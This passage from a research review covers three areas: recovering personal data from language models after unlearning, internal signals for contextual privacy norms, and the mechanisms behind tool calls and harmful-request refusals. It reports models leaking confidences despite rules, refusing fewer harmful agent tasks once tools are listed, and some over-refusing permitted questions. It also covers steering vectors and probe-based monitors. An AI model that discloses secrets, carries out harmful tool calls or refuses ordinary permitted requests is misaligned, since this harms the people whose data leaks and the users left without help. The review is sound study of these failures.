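The informed method's success suggests that knowing where the data is stored helps, but the method also could not directly damage data about the people to be remembered, because that data was in separate slices. Its training objective was different from that of the other methods too. Running the same method on a random 15 per cent of the weights would show how much of the benefit came from choosing the right weights.

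### How much comes back

Two other studies from 2026 tested models that had learned personal data without any restriction on where to store it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, trained Llama 3.2 3B on a mixture of Enron emails and news, then applied 19 removal methods. They asked for each personal detail directly, then with a few worked examples in the prompt, and finally after a small amount of further training. They also trained a comparison model on the news alone. The table gives the share of details recovered for the original model, the comparison model and four of the methods:

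| Model | Direct question | With examples | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% |
| Never trained on the emails | 0.0% | 5.0% | 13.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% |
| NPO | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% |
| DPO | 0.0% | 30.6% | 66.0% |
| RMU | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.3% |

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the private text less likely, and NPO is a more controlled version of the same idea. DPO trains the model towards a replacement answer. All three seem to work very well when tested with direct questions, but further training recovers almost as much from the treated models as from the original. The comparison model, which never saw the emails, guesses 13 per cent correctly, presumably because many work addresses follow from a person's name. The other 41 or so percentage points recovered after gradient ascent must come from information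 that survived the removal.

RMU comes much closer to the comparison model. It disrupts the activations in the later part of the network instead of training only on the final answers. But it also lowered the model's score on questions about the news from 27.4 to 8.4, so it removed much more than the emails.

Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to "shallow forgetting". With NPO, the similarity between a layer's activations before and after removal stayed above 0.98 until layer 24 of 28. When they instead pulled the activations from layer 20 onwards back towards those of the base model, recovery after further training fell to between 30 and 34 per cent, with little harm to question answering. Recovery was 48 to 49 per cent when they started at layer 16 or layer 24. This is evidence that the depth of the intervention matters, although similar activations don't prove that a layer stores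 the data.

A second finding suggests that many of these edits act on a model's general ability to answer such questions. Chen and colleagues applied the removal methods to the details of only some of the people in the emails, but the others' details became just as hard to obtain. After one form of gradient ascent, further training restored 53 per cent of the details in both groups. Two people's details were more likely to fade together if those details would have changed the weights in similar ways during training (a correlation of 0.73). Whether the two people had exchanged emails did not predict this.

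In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) recovered removed data without further training. They trained DeepSeek 7B and Qwen3 8B on the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people, then tried five removal methods on a small selection of these details. With access to the models' scores for every possible next token, they looked for traces of the true answers. After one form of gradient ascent, the DeepSeek model produced nonsense when asked for a postcode, but they could still recover about 97 per cent of the targeted postcodes from its scores, because removal had distorted the scores in a way that revealed the answer. On the same test, a model that had never been trained on the data stayed close to chance.

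The 97 per cent figure comes from only five people's postcodes, which Hu and colleagues scored character by character, not as complete postcodes. Their other results support the same conclusion, however. One method trained the model to say that it didn't know, and the model learned to decline the question while keeping the answer. Its error on birth years was 82 per cent of the maximum when measured by ordinary questions, but 3 per cent when Hu and colleagues read the scores. NPO was more resistant, but some traces remained.

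### Do planted locations resemble natural ones?

*PrivUn* and the study by Hu and colleagues are good evidence that common removal methods suppress data instead of erasing it, and neither relies on data planted in known locations. The claim that these methods also change the wrong weights depends on *LACUNA*, which did plant data in chosen slices of the model, so it may not hold if models naturally store data differently.

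In one respect, these results probably don't carry over to ordinarily trained models. Boglioni and colleagues scattered each slice at random over individual weights, so every large component contains about the same share of the weights to be forgotten. A method that selects whole layers or heads can hardly score above 0.5 on this test, however well it selects them. AlphaEdit and MemFlex did no better when the researchers scored only the components these methods could edit, as expected if the weights inside those components are also a random mixture. If ordinary training concentrates personal data in particular components, such methods could do better on ordinarily trained models. SimNPO's low score is more informative because it could change any weight.

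Boglioni and colleagues also tried slices made of whole attention heads and neurons, and the models memorised the profiles about as well. They chose individual weights because this requires no assumptions about a model's architecture. Slices made of whole heads and neurons would be a fairer test of removal methods that look for components.

The size of the slices is another difference. The models failed to memorise enough with 1 or 2 per cent of the weights, and 5 per cent was the smallest share that worked. In the 1B model, that is tens of millions of weights for about 200 people. Ordinary training might need fewer weights, because it can use whichever suit the data best, or it might spread the data much more widely, because nothing confines it. It is also unlikely to store the data of the people to be forgotten so separately from everyone else's.

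Boglioni and colleagues accept that memorised data may not be very localised in ordinary models, in which case no search could find a small set of weights to edit. They suggest that developers who must train on sensitive data confine it to chosen weights or modules from the start, so they know where to look if they later need to remove it.

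## What makes a model keep or reveal a confidence?

Suppose Maria messages her friend Tom in confidence that her marriage is in trouble. Later, a colleague of hers writes to ask Tom why she has seemed so tired, and a language model with access to Tom's messages drafts the reply. The secret is in the model's input, rather than memorised from its training data. Researchers have found signals inside models that distinguish proper from improper sharing, but it is much less clear that models use these signals when they reply.

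### Contextual integrity

Most of this research draws on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Nissenbaum (2004) proposed in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*. Under this theory, information should move in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from. Privacy in this sense differs from secrecy, because many settings require people to share information.

In a later article, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) describes a flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information and "transmission principle", the terms on which it passes, such as "in confidence" or "with consent". As one example, she describes people's anger when a good friend reveals details of their troubled marriage. If Tom told Maria's colleague about her problem, he would break the terms on which she told him. But if she had asked him to explain it to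 a marriage counsellor, he could properly pass on the same facts. A filter that checks only for sensitive topics can't distinguish these cases.

People don't always agree on what an AI agent should keep private. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked 599 people to judge messages and other actions by AI agents. Pairs of annotators agreed 78.4 per cent of the time on whether a response leaked sensitive information. The researchers had selected cases in which models had flagged at least one response as a leak, so agreement may be higher on simpler cases.

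### Looking for the norm inside a model

In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) studied four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. They generated 500 pairs of scenarios from templates, covering ten types of information. The two scenarios in a pair had the same subject and information but different recipients and terms for sharing it. For example, Tom might discuss Maria's marriage with a counsellor to get help for her, or with colleagues as gossip. Each scenario ended with an unfinished judgement, "From a privacy standpoint, this practice is", and they recorded the residual stream at the last token in every layer.

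They looked for the norm in two ways. First, they subtracted one activation from the other in each pair and found the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which the differences vary most. Second, they trained a linear probe at each layer. They evaluated both methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen proper scenario gets a higher score than a randomly chosen improper one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

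On the researchers' own scenarios, the principal component scored 0.53 in early layers and over 0.90 in deeper ones, while the best probe scored 1 in every model. They then used CONFAIDE, a benchmark from *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* by Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues (2023). Its simpler tiers draw on a study of people's privacy expectations. On CONFAIDE, one principal component scored 0.43, three together scored 0.77, and a probe trained only on the templates scored up to 0.84.

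Wang and colleagues conclude that no single direction captures contextual privacy. But a linear probe scored 0.84 using a single direction, its weight vector. The principal component's score of 0.43 may be low because of how they calculated the component. As they describe the method, they subtracted the average difference first. If two pairs differ by (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). The first component then points along the second entry and misses the difference that both pairs share. This can't be the whole explanation, since the component did well on the original scenarios, but it makes the low score weak evidence against a single direction.

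### Norms or wording?

A probe could score perfectly on templates by recognising a few phrases, without detecting anything about privacy itself. In one of the published pairs, a doctor discusses a diagnosis with a specialist "to determine the best treatment plan" or at a dinner party "for casual conversation". The probe scored 0.84 on CONFAIDE, so it learned something that carries over to other texts, though this might still be vocabulary that tends to go with improper sharing.

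Similar probes have failed when researchers changed the wording. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious requests were 99 per cent accurate on data like their training set but only about 23 to 30 per cent accurate on a cleaned version. Wang and colleagues don't report comparing the probe with a classifier trained on the words alone, which would be a direct check.

They also tested whether models represent the type of information, the recipient and the terms separately. They varied one of these parameters at a time across five values. For example, the recipient could be a specialist, a relative, an employer, a stranger or a journalist. For each parameter, they found the four dimensions that best separated its five values. Using these dimensions, they could identify that parameter's value almost perfectly, but their accuracy for the other two parameters was close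 to the chance rate of 20 per cent.

This is good evidence that the models represent the three kinds of detail separately, but not that they represent a norm. Identifying the recipient requires only telling "a stranger" from "a journalist", so a model could represent that a colleague is asking about Maria without representing that Tom should keep quiet.

### Recognising a norm and following it

Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 200 role-plays, half of which made sharing appropriate and half of which did not. In a typical case, the model plays a person whose friend has confided a diagnosis, and a colleague asks about the friend at lunch. Another language model, acting as judge, rated Llama as disclosing private information in 42.5 per cent of the role-plays and replying appropriately in the other 57.5 per cent, so by this measure it did not over-refuse. If the judge counted only improper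 disclosures, Llama revealed the secret in 85 of the 100 cases where it should have kept it.

The researchers call this a "privacy awareness gap", meaning that the models encode the norm and still break it, much as a model can recognise harm and still make a tool call. The evidence for the gap is indirect, because the probe and the role-plays used different prompts. The probe read activations while the model was judging a described practice, but the researchers don't report applying it during the role-plays. The model may represent the norm when asked for a judgement but not in conversation. The role-plays also told the model to respond as a character would, so it may have revealed confidences because it was playing someone who would gossip.

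Models don't reliably withhold information even when explicitly told to. In *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention*, Kim, Yang and Jung (2026) gave models a user profile and a list of the details the user allowed them to share. In cases where the list required the model to withhold something it could otherwise have shared, Qwen2.5 7B behaved as it had without the list 51 per cent of the time, and Gemma 3 4B did so 74 per cent of the time. Qwen tended to refuse too much, so some of its unchanged answers may already have been refusals.

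In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) gave one AI agent a secret and a rule against sharing it, then had a second agent ask for it repeatedly. A probe read the first agent's activations just before each of its outputs. On new episodes with Qwen3 32B, the probe ranked outputs that revealed the secret above others from the same scenario and round with an AUROC of 0.98. A classifier trained on words alone scored 0.96, so the activations added little. In earlier episodes, a probe for whether the agent would ever reveal the secret scored only 0.53.

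When Raghav replaced the rule with one that permitted sharing and replayed the disclosures, the probe's scores typically didn't change. In new episodes, the probe also flagged 97 to 100 per cent of disclosures made right after the agent had read the secret, whether or not the rule allowed them. Among disclosures made at other times, it flagged 61 per cent of the forbidden ones and 33 per cent of the permitted ones, but the agent had been under pressure only in the forbidden cases. In Maria's case, such a probe might show that Tom's model is about to mention her marriage without showing whether it should.

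### Steering along three directions

If the models do encode the norm, strengthening that signal might make them follow it. Wang and colleagues calculated a direction for each of the three parameters, the first principal component of the activations as that parameter varied. They scaled each direction to length 1 and added all three to the residual stream in five layers:

*h′* = *h* + α (*v*type + *v*recipient + *v*terms)

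Steering at α = 1 reduced disclosures in Llama 3.1's role-plays from 42.5 per cent to 5 per cent in the main results table, but to 0.5 per cent in the text and two other tables. The lower figure matches the reported reduction of 98.8 per cent. The judge found 90 per cent of the replies appropriate, so between 5 and 9.5 per cent failed for reasons other than disclosure, such as refusing when sharing was fine. Steering along one general privacy direction reduced disclosures only to 21.5 per cent.

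The researchers then applied the same directions to a harder tier of CONFAIDE, which has 270 scenarios about confidences among several people, and to PrivaCI-Bench, which covers data handling that privacy laws prohibit. The table gives the percentage of replies that leaked private information:

| Model | CONFAIDE, unsteered | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | PrivaCI-Bench, unsteered | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
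| Llama 3.1 | 24.1 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 15.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 38.5 | 33.0 | 15.2 | 16.5 | 12.7 | 12.0 |
| Mistral | 25.9 | 5.2 | 1.9 | 10.7 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Llama 2 | 23.7 | 27.4 | 43.3 | 22.5 | 18.7 | 19.3 |

Steering reduced leaks in three models on both benchmarks, but it made them much more common in Llama 2 on CONFAIDE. Wang and colleagues don't give a separate rate of over-refusal for either benchmark, which matters because Llama 3.1 refused in 70 per cent of the CONFAIDE scenarios even without steering.

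The damage to ordinary answers is a more serious problem. On 200 instructions unrelated to privacy, Llama 3.1's average helpfulness score fell from 4.58 to 1.04 at α = 0.5, on a scale from 1 to 5. At α = 1, it got the lowest possible score for helpfulness, coherence and relevance. Some of its success in keeping secrets could therefore come from writing nonsense. The researchers intended their measure of appropriate replies to penalise this, but their published judge prompt has no criterion for whether a reply makes sense.

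The choice of steering directions seems to affect how often a model leaks, beyond the effect of general damage. Steering Llama 3.1 along the single privacy direction at α = 1 harmed ordinary answers about as much as steering along all three directions at α = 0.5, with helpfulness scores of 1.07 and 1.04. But the model leaked in 21.9 per cent of CONFAIDE scenarios with the single direction and in only 2.6 per cent with the three. A comparison with random directions would be better evidence.

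Steering Llama 3.1 with any one of the three directions alone made it leak more on CONFAIDE. At α = 0.5, the leakage rate rose from 24.1 per cent to 58.5 per cent for information type, 62.6 per cent for recipient and 53.3 per cent for terms. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already partly follows the norms, and that changing only one parameter upsets the balance. Each direction alone reduced leaks in their own role-plays, but they ran that test at α = 1, so the difference may come from the steering strength as well as the scenarios.

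Another of their results makes this explanation doubtful. They generated new examples for all five of Nissenbaum's parameters and recalculated the directions. Steering with the recipient direction alone, at α = 1 on the role-plays, had reduced disclosures to 18.5 per cent in the first experiment but raised them to 53 per cent in the second. The researchers attribute this to noise from the two extra directions, but those weren't in use in the recipient-only test. The steered layers may have changed, or the new examples may have produced a different direction. A principal component also has no natural sign, so the same calculation can return a direction or its opposite. A direction whose effect reverses with new examples is unlikely to be the model's own representation of who may hear a secret.

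### Has steering found the mechanism?

Two other methods reduce disclosure without showing what normally controls it. In *SALT*, Batra, Tillman and colleagues (2025) worked on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. These models often repeat private details in that reasoning. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) told such models to use placeholders instead, but the models still used at least one real detail in 19 to 78 per cent of cases.

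Batra and colleagues computed the difference in mean activations between reasoning with and without leaks, then steered the models along that difference at the last layer and the last input token. The share of reasoning texts containing leaks fell from 72.7 to 59.5 per cent in QwQ 32B, from 38.5 to 31.6 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 7.7 to 5.3 per cent in a small DeepSeek model. Final answer quality fell somewhat in Llama and rose slightly in the other two.

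A single direction can thus reduce leaks, but where it was applied limits what the result can show. The last layer's output at one position affects later positions only through the token it produces. If Batra and colleagues edited that output, as is usual, they could directly change only the first token of the reasoning, and any further effect came through that token. They also found that the neurons whose activity differed most between leaking and non-leaking cases were concentrated in what they call late layers. The peaks were around layers 14 to 15 of 28 in DeepSeek, 18 to 22 of 32 in Llama and 49 to 51 of 64 in QwQ, or between halfway and four-fifths of the way through each model.

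Kim and colleagues trained probes to predict from each attention head whether the model should answer or refuse, and selected the heads with the most accurate probes. For each new question, their method takes a vote among those heads' probes to choose the right response. It then either replaces the heads' outputs with averages from refusals or pushes them towards answering. With a policy that allowed only contact details, the edit reduced the share of permitted questions that Qwen2.5 7B refused from 75.6 to 18.9 per cent, and the share of forbidden questions it answered from 3.1 to 1.8 per cent.

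With the same number of random heads, wrongful refusals fell to 54.2 per cent, so the choice of heads accounts for much of the gain under this policy. When the policy allowed health details, random heads produced most of the gain, cutting refusals from 41.5 to 29.9 per cent, compared with 26.6 per cent for the selected heads. The method also adds a step that the original model lacks, in which trained probes vote on the answer and the edit imposes the result. The method could be a useful safeguard for Tom's messages even if the selected heads play no special part in the unedited model's decision.

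Steering can also change behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared steering with the natural change in activations when a model performs a task, such as translating English into Spanish. In the two cases they tested, the effective steering vectors were 26 and 77 times as long as the typical natural change, and vectors of natural length had very little effect. Wang and colleagues don't make this comparison for privacy, but the collapse in ordinary answers suggests that their steering vector was also unnaturally large.

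*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves, under fairly general assumptions, that almost no steered activation exactly matches one that a prompt could produce. This alone is little evidence about mechanism, since even a tiny change to an activation would usually produce one that no prompt could. The size of the change and its effect on later computation are more informative.

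Shih and colleagues trained models to track a hidden state through a series of moves, then edited the models' internal representation of that state without changing the text. In 80 to 91 per cent of the informative cases, the model applied the next move to the edited state, compared with about 2 per cent for random edits of the same kind. A similar test for privacy would edit the model's representation of the recipient from Maria's colleague to her counsellor. If the model uses that representation to apply the privacy norm, it should now share what Maria allowed Tom to tell the counsellor, and still withhold anything she asked him to tell nobody.

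## Which components decide whether a tool call goes ahead?

A model with access to Tom's email account could draft a reply to Maria's colleague and send it. The email goes out only if the model chooses to call the email tool, doesn't refuse because the email would do harm, and gets any required approval from a person or a software check. Researchers have traced the choice to call a tool in some detail, and they can partly explain why models refuse fewer harmful requests when tools are available. But no published study appears to have located the components behind a model's decision to stop and ask a person first.

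### One verb and one vector

Gong and colleagues traced Qwen3-8B's decision to call a tool, using their 500 pairs of coding requests in which changing one verb turns a tool call into a text reply. They switched off the model's written reasoning so that the first token would show whether it was making a call. Each prompt contained the coding task, role instructions, a description of a file-writing tool and a template for formatting a call. The requests used five verbs for action, including "write" and "save", and five for comment, including "discuss" and "review". They used 300 pairs to find the relevant activations and 200 to test them.

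The first experiment copied activations from the action run into the comment run, one layer and position at a time. Copying had its effect at the verb's position in early layers and at the last position of the prompt in later layers. By layer 24 of 36, copying the residual stream at the last position alone made the model call the tool on every test prompt.

That result alone says little about mechanism. The same copy at the final layer would always work, because it would include the finished prediction. It is more informative that a single average can replace the copies. Gong and colleagues subtracted the comment activations from the action activations at layer 24 in each training pair and averaged the differences:

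*v* = mean(*h*action − *h*comment)

They call *v* the tool-call vector. On the test prompts, the marker that opens a tool call had an average score of 32.28 after action verbs and 25.11 after comment verbs. Adding *v* to the comment prompts raised their score to 32.50. Sufficiency is the share of the original gap that this closes:

sufficiency = (32.50 − 25.11) / (32.28 − 25.11) = 7.39 / 7.17 = 1.03

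A value just above 1 means the vector slightly overshot the natural difference. Subtracting *v* from the action prompts lowered their score to 24.80, which gives a necessity of 7.48 / 7.17, or 1.04. The model's choices also changed completely. It called the tool on all the comment prompts with *v* added and on none of the action prompts with *v* subtracted.

Random vectors of the same length had much less effect than *v*. In a separate set of pairs, adding a random vector at layer 24 made the model call the tool on 18.7 per cent of comment prompts, while adding one at layer 25 had no effect. Some of the calls at layer 24 could therefore come from disturbing the activations in almost any direction, but most depend on the direction of *v*.

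### A tendency to call and the features that suppress it

One might expect verbs such as "write" to create a signal for calling the tool. Gong and colleagues found that the prompt already creates a strong tendency to call, and that verbs such as "discuss" suppress it. To find the source of this tendency, they removed parts of the prompt and measured the probability of a call. They compared comment verbs with neutral ones such as "handle" and "consider":

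| Parts of the prompt kept | Neutral verb | Comment verb |
|---|---|---|
| Role, tool description and format template | 85% | 0.4% |
| Role and tool description | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| Role and format template | 95% | 41% |
| Format template only | 100% | 99.5% |

With only the format template, the model almost always tries to call a tool, even though the prompt describes none. The tool description makes the model more sensitive to what the user wants. Empty messages and unrelated questions led to no calls, so the template doesn't force a call on every message.

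The template includes the call marker, so part of its effect may come from giving the model an example to copy. The experiment also counts only calls that begin with this marker. A model that had not seen the template might try to call the tool in another format, and the experiment would not count that attempt.

Most of the tool-call vector forms in layers 20 to 23. MLPs contribute about 78 per cent of it there and attention heads the rest. Gong and colleagues used transcoders to split the MLPs' outputs into features, and scored each feature by how much it widens the gap between the two kinds of request:

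contribution = (activation on action requests − activation on comment requests) × (output along *v*)

Suppose a feature has an average activation of 1 on action requests and 5 on comment requests, and each unit of activation moves the residual stream by −0.5 along *v*. Its contribution is (1 − 5) × (−0.5) = 2. It widens the gap mainly by pushing comment requests away from a call. Across the four layers, features more active on comment requests made about twice the total contribution of those more active on action requests. Many of the features more active on comment requests respond to analysis verbs or to signs that a tool is unnecessary.

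Gong and colleagues switched off the five strongest suppressing features, out of about 655,000. The model then called the tool on 25.5 per cent of comment requests, up from none. This is good evidence that those features suppress calls. But the model still answered the other three-quarters in text, so many weaker features or other components must also help to suppress them.

When the model is about to call the tool, three attention heads after layer 24 shift their attention from the role instructions to the format template. Adding *v* to a comment prompt makes these heads contribute about as much to the call marker as they do on action prompts. A feature in layer 34 then helps produce the marker. When Gong and colleagues set this feature on comment prompts to its activation on action prompts, the model called the tool 37 per cent of the time. The rate was 6.5 per cent with a control feature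 and 41 per cent when they replaced the whole MLP's output. They also searched for a circuit that could reproduce the choice, but a close match needed components spread widely through the network. The vector is therefore a convenient place to control the choice, but it depends on much other computation.

### Other tools and longer sessions

To test whether a vector derived from coding requests was specific to coding, Gong and colleagues tried it on web searches, database queries and emails, with 100 new pairs for each. They kept its direction and adjusted its length using separate examples from each domain. Adding the vector caused a call in every case and subtracting it prevented every call, while random vectors of the same length had no effect.

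Results were weaker in τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service sessions with 5,000 to 16,000 tokens of context and 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting the original vector suppressed 36.7 per cent of the model's calls, and adding it induced a call on 70.0 per cent of turns that would otherwise have been text. Random vectors changed at most 1.5 per cent.

Adding the vector raised the call marker's score by 19.4 on average in these sessions, compared with 7.4 in the coding prompts, yet the model still replied in text on 30 per cent of turns. In many sessions, the model was probably much further from making a call to begin with. Gong and colleagues had kept only coding pairs in which changing one word reversed the model's choice, so these pairs were likely to be close to the boundary between calling a tool and replying in text.

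The same analysis was repeated in six other models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families, with a new vector derived for each. Across all seven models, sufficiency ranged from 0.81 to 1.03 and necessity from 0.61 to 1.04. Features more active on comment requests made the larger contribution in every model. But results in the longer sessions varied widely. Subtracting the vector suppressed between 36.7 per cent (Qwen3-8B) and 97 per cent (Qwen3-14B) of calls. Adding it induced calls on between 7.5 per cent (Qwen3.5-4B) and 92 per cent (Mistral Small 3.2) of text turns.

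The low figure for Qwen3.5-4B is surprising because Gong and colleagues derived that model's vector from τ²-Bench conversations instead of coding tasks. They also derived Mistral's vector from such conversations, so Mistral's success in the sessions is weaker evidence of transfer than the results for models whose vectors came from code.

The vector also affected requests that only imply a need for a tool, such as questions beginning "Is it true that". In Qwen3-8B, subtracting it prevented 93 per cent of the calls the model would otherwise have made, and subtracting one and a half times the vector prevented all of them. A random vector of that larger size prevented 16 per cent. In Qwen3.5-9B, the real vector prevented every call, but a random vector of the same size prevented 74 per cent. Almost any large disturbance can stop that model from calling a tool on these requests, so the real vector's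 result is not very informative.

Gong and colleagues studied only whether a model starts a call, not whether it picks the right tool, fills in the details correctly or completes the task. They identified broad groups of features that suppress calls, but not the exact computation that leads from the wording of a request to the vector. They caution that implicit requests may reach the same internal state by a different route.

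Most of their experiments exclude written reasoning, although many agents reason before they act. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) studied tool-call decisions with reasoning included, in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Before either model wrote any reasoning, probes predicted with over 90 per cent accuracy whether it would call a tool, on both benchmarks tested. The probes' accuracy then fell while the model was reasoning. Steering the models along the early signal changed some decisions, whereas steering with a similar-sized direction for true and false statements changed none. The early signal therefore influences the decision, but the drop in accuracy is a reason to doubt that the signal determines it.

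### Does the model need a tool?

A model may call a tool it doesn't need, to look up a fact it could have recalled, or fail to call one it does need and guess at a calculation it can't do. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured need by making each model answer 3,150 single-step tasks without tools. They labelled the tool necessary for tasks the model failed and unnecessary for the rest. The tasks ranged from simple sums to arithmetic with trillions, and from naming the capital of France to answering questions about invented places.

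They then trained a linear probe on 900 of the tasks, using activations from every layer at the last token of the prompt. On the other tasks, it separated necessary from unnecessary calls with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 in six Qwen and Llama models. The AUROC was still between 0.83 and 0.96 within each level of difficulty, so the probe can't be relying only on signs of overall difficulty, such as large numbers. It might still be detecting kinds of task that the model usually fails.

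The models' behaviour followed this signal poorly. On 750 easy tasks, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 tool calls. When told to use tools sparingly, models made fewer calls, but they also skipped calls they needed. The Llama models did worse when asked to reason first about whether they needed a tool, because they often described a call without producing a valid one. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 per cent.

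Sun and colleagues used the probe to choose an opening sentence for the model's reply, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool." This cut tool calls by 38 per cent on average and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. They conclude that models "already know" when they need a tool but fail to act on it. The practical result is strong, but the intervention changes the text that the model continues, not the signal that the probe reads, so it doesn't show that the model ever uses that signal.

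Other probes have had more mixed results. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026), working at the bank Barclays, trained two kinds of probe on GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. One predicted whether the next step in a recorded task was a tool call, and the other predicted whether that call was of low, medium or high risk. Both used features from sparse autoencoders. The tool-call probe was 75.3 per cent accurate in GPT-OSS and 71.4 per cent in Gemma, on a test set divided roughly evenly between steps with and without calls. Probes trained directly on the activations did better, but Tatsat and Shater preferred features because an auditor can inspect them.

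The risk probe scored higher, at 90.3 per cent in GPT-OSS and 88.5 per cent in Gemma, but most of the calls were low-risk, so always answering "low" would have scored 88.8 and 86.7 per cent. The probe did identify 49 of the 69 high-risk calls in GPT-OSS and 61 of the 89 in Gemma, which makes it more useful than the overall accuracy suggests. Risk here depends on keywords for the type of action, such as logging in or sending a message, and not on whether anyone had authorised it.

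Tatsat and Shater also removed the ten features that mattered most to the tool-need probe in GPT-OSS. This changed the probe's prediction in four of ten cases, while removing random features had a negligible effect. However, they removed the features only from the probe's input. They point out that this shows what their monitor relies on, and that testing the model's own choice would require changing the features while the model writes its reply. Many of the top features respond to numbers or formal language, which may go with tool use in this dataset without causing it.

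On a second set of tasks, Gemma called a tool at 98.5 per cent of steps where none was needed, although the probe correctly predicted whether a tool was needed 77.7 per cent of the time overall. A monitor for need may therefore differ most from the model's behaviour in the cases where it would help most. *Structured but Silent* (2026) found a similar mismatch in four model families, where probes identified the capabilities a task required more reliably than the models did when asked to classify the task.

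### Refusing a harmful call

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez and colleagues tried to find out which change in the prompt makes models refuse fewer harmful requests when they have tools. They gave eight open models harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public test set for agents, under five conditions.

In the first condition, the model was an ordinary assistant with no tools. In the second, the prompt described it as an autonomous agent but still supplied no tools. The third and fourth supplied the relevant tools but asked for an answer in prose. The agent prompt in the fourth also encouraged tool calls, whereas the researchers had removed that encouragement from the third. In the fifth, they told the model to carry out the task with the tools. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused:

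| Model | Chat | Agent prompt | Tools listed | Tools listed and encouraged | Told to call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
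| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 82.6 | 79.4 |

Refusals fell by between 15.5 percentage points (Gemma 4 12B) and 84.4 points (Llama 3.1 8B) from the first condition to the last. Calling the model an agent had little consistent effect. Listing the tools lowered refusals in every model, even though the prompt asked for prose.

Some of the difference between chat and tool use may come from how Rodríguez and colleagues counted refusals. They used another language model to judge the chat replies, but for tool use they checked whether the model had called the harmful function. The figures for the Llama models are especially uncertain because most of their chat refusals gave no reason, and the researchers accept that a different definition of refusal could change the rates. These problems matter less when comparing the conditions with tools,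 where refusals also fell in every model when the prompt included an instruction to act.

Rodríguez and colleagues tested whether the models had stopped recognising harm by calculating one harm direction from chat prompts and another from prompts with tools. The chat direction still separated harmful from harmless requests when tools were present, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91. The separation was usually slightly worse than in chat, but the difference was far too small to explain a drop in refusals from 94 to 10 per cent. The two directions were only partly alike, with cosine similarities between 0.22 and 0.71.

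They then compared requests with similar readings on a common harm scale. Suppose a model refuses half of the requests with a reading of 1 in chat, but refuses half only at a reading of 5 when it has tools. It would usually refuse a request with a reading of 3 in chat, but usually carry out one with the same reading when it has tools. Rodríguez and colleagues found this kind of higher threshold with tools in all eight models. The gap was largest for the third of requests with the lowest harm readings, where refusal rates were 43 to 98 points lower with tools.

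This fits the idea that tools change how a model responds to harm more than how well it detects harm, but using a common scale for both settings may be a weakness. If the direction for harm differs a lot between them, the same reading may mean different things. Rodríguez and colleagues also took their readings at the last position before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues had found that activations mostly reflect the coming refusal. The "harm" readings could therefore include some of the refusal they are meant to explain. Where Rodríguez and colleagues could estimate both directions, the harm and refusal directions were closely aligned.

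They also looked for the neurons behind the harm signal in four late layers. For each model, they selected one group of neurons that contributed more to the signal in chat and another that contributed more with tools, then replaced each group's activations with their average on harmless requests. In all seven models with a conventional design, the neurons selected for one setting mattered more to the harm signal in that setting than either the neurons selected for the other setting or random neurons from the same layers with similar total contributions. Matching the random neurons by contribution makes this a stricter control than the random sets in most studies of safety neurons, because it rules out the possibility that any neurons with large contributions would have the same effect.

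Rodríguez and colleagues measured the strength of the harm signal in the last layer, though, not how many requests the model refused after losing these neurons. The experiment shows that partly different neurons support the harm signal in chat and in tool use, but it doesn't identify the neurons that set the higher threshold for refusal. A similar experiment with attention heads found no consistent split. The neuron result also didn't carry over straightforwardly to gpt-oss, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP units.

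The researchers also found that refusals were generally easier to disrupt in tool use than in chat, whether they altered the prompt or the activations. They don't know which stage of training causes this difference, and they did not test models that reason before acting. A smaller experiment on the disclosure of private information gave similar results.

This work may be related to the tool-call vector. Listing tools and a call format makes a model more likely to call a tool, and a refusal may have to overcome that tendency, which would show up as a higher threshold. Nobody seems to have tested this, but one could subtract the tool-call vector while a model handles harmful requests. If the tendency to call tools causes the higher threshold, explicit refusals should become more common. If the model instead describes the harmful action in prose without carrying it out, the vector affects only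 the form of the response.

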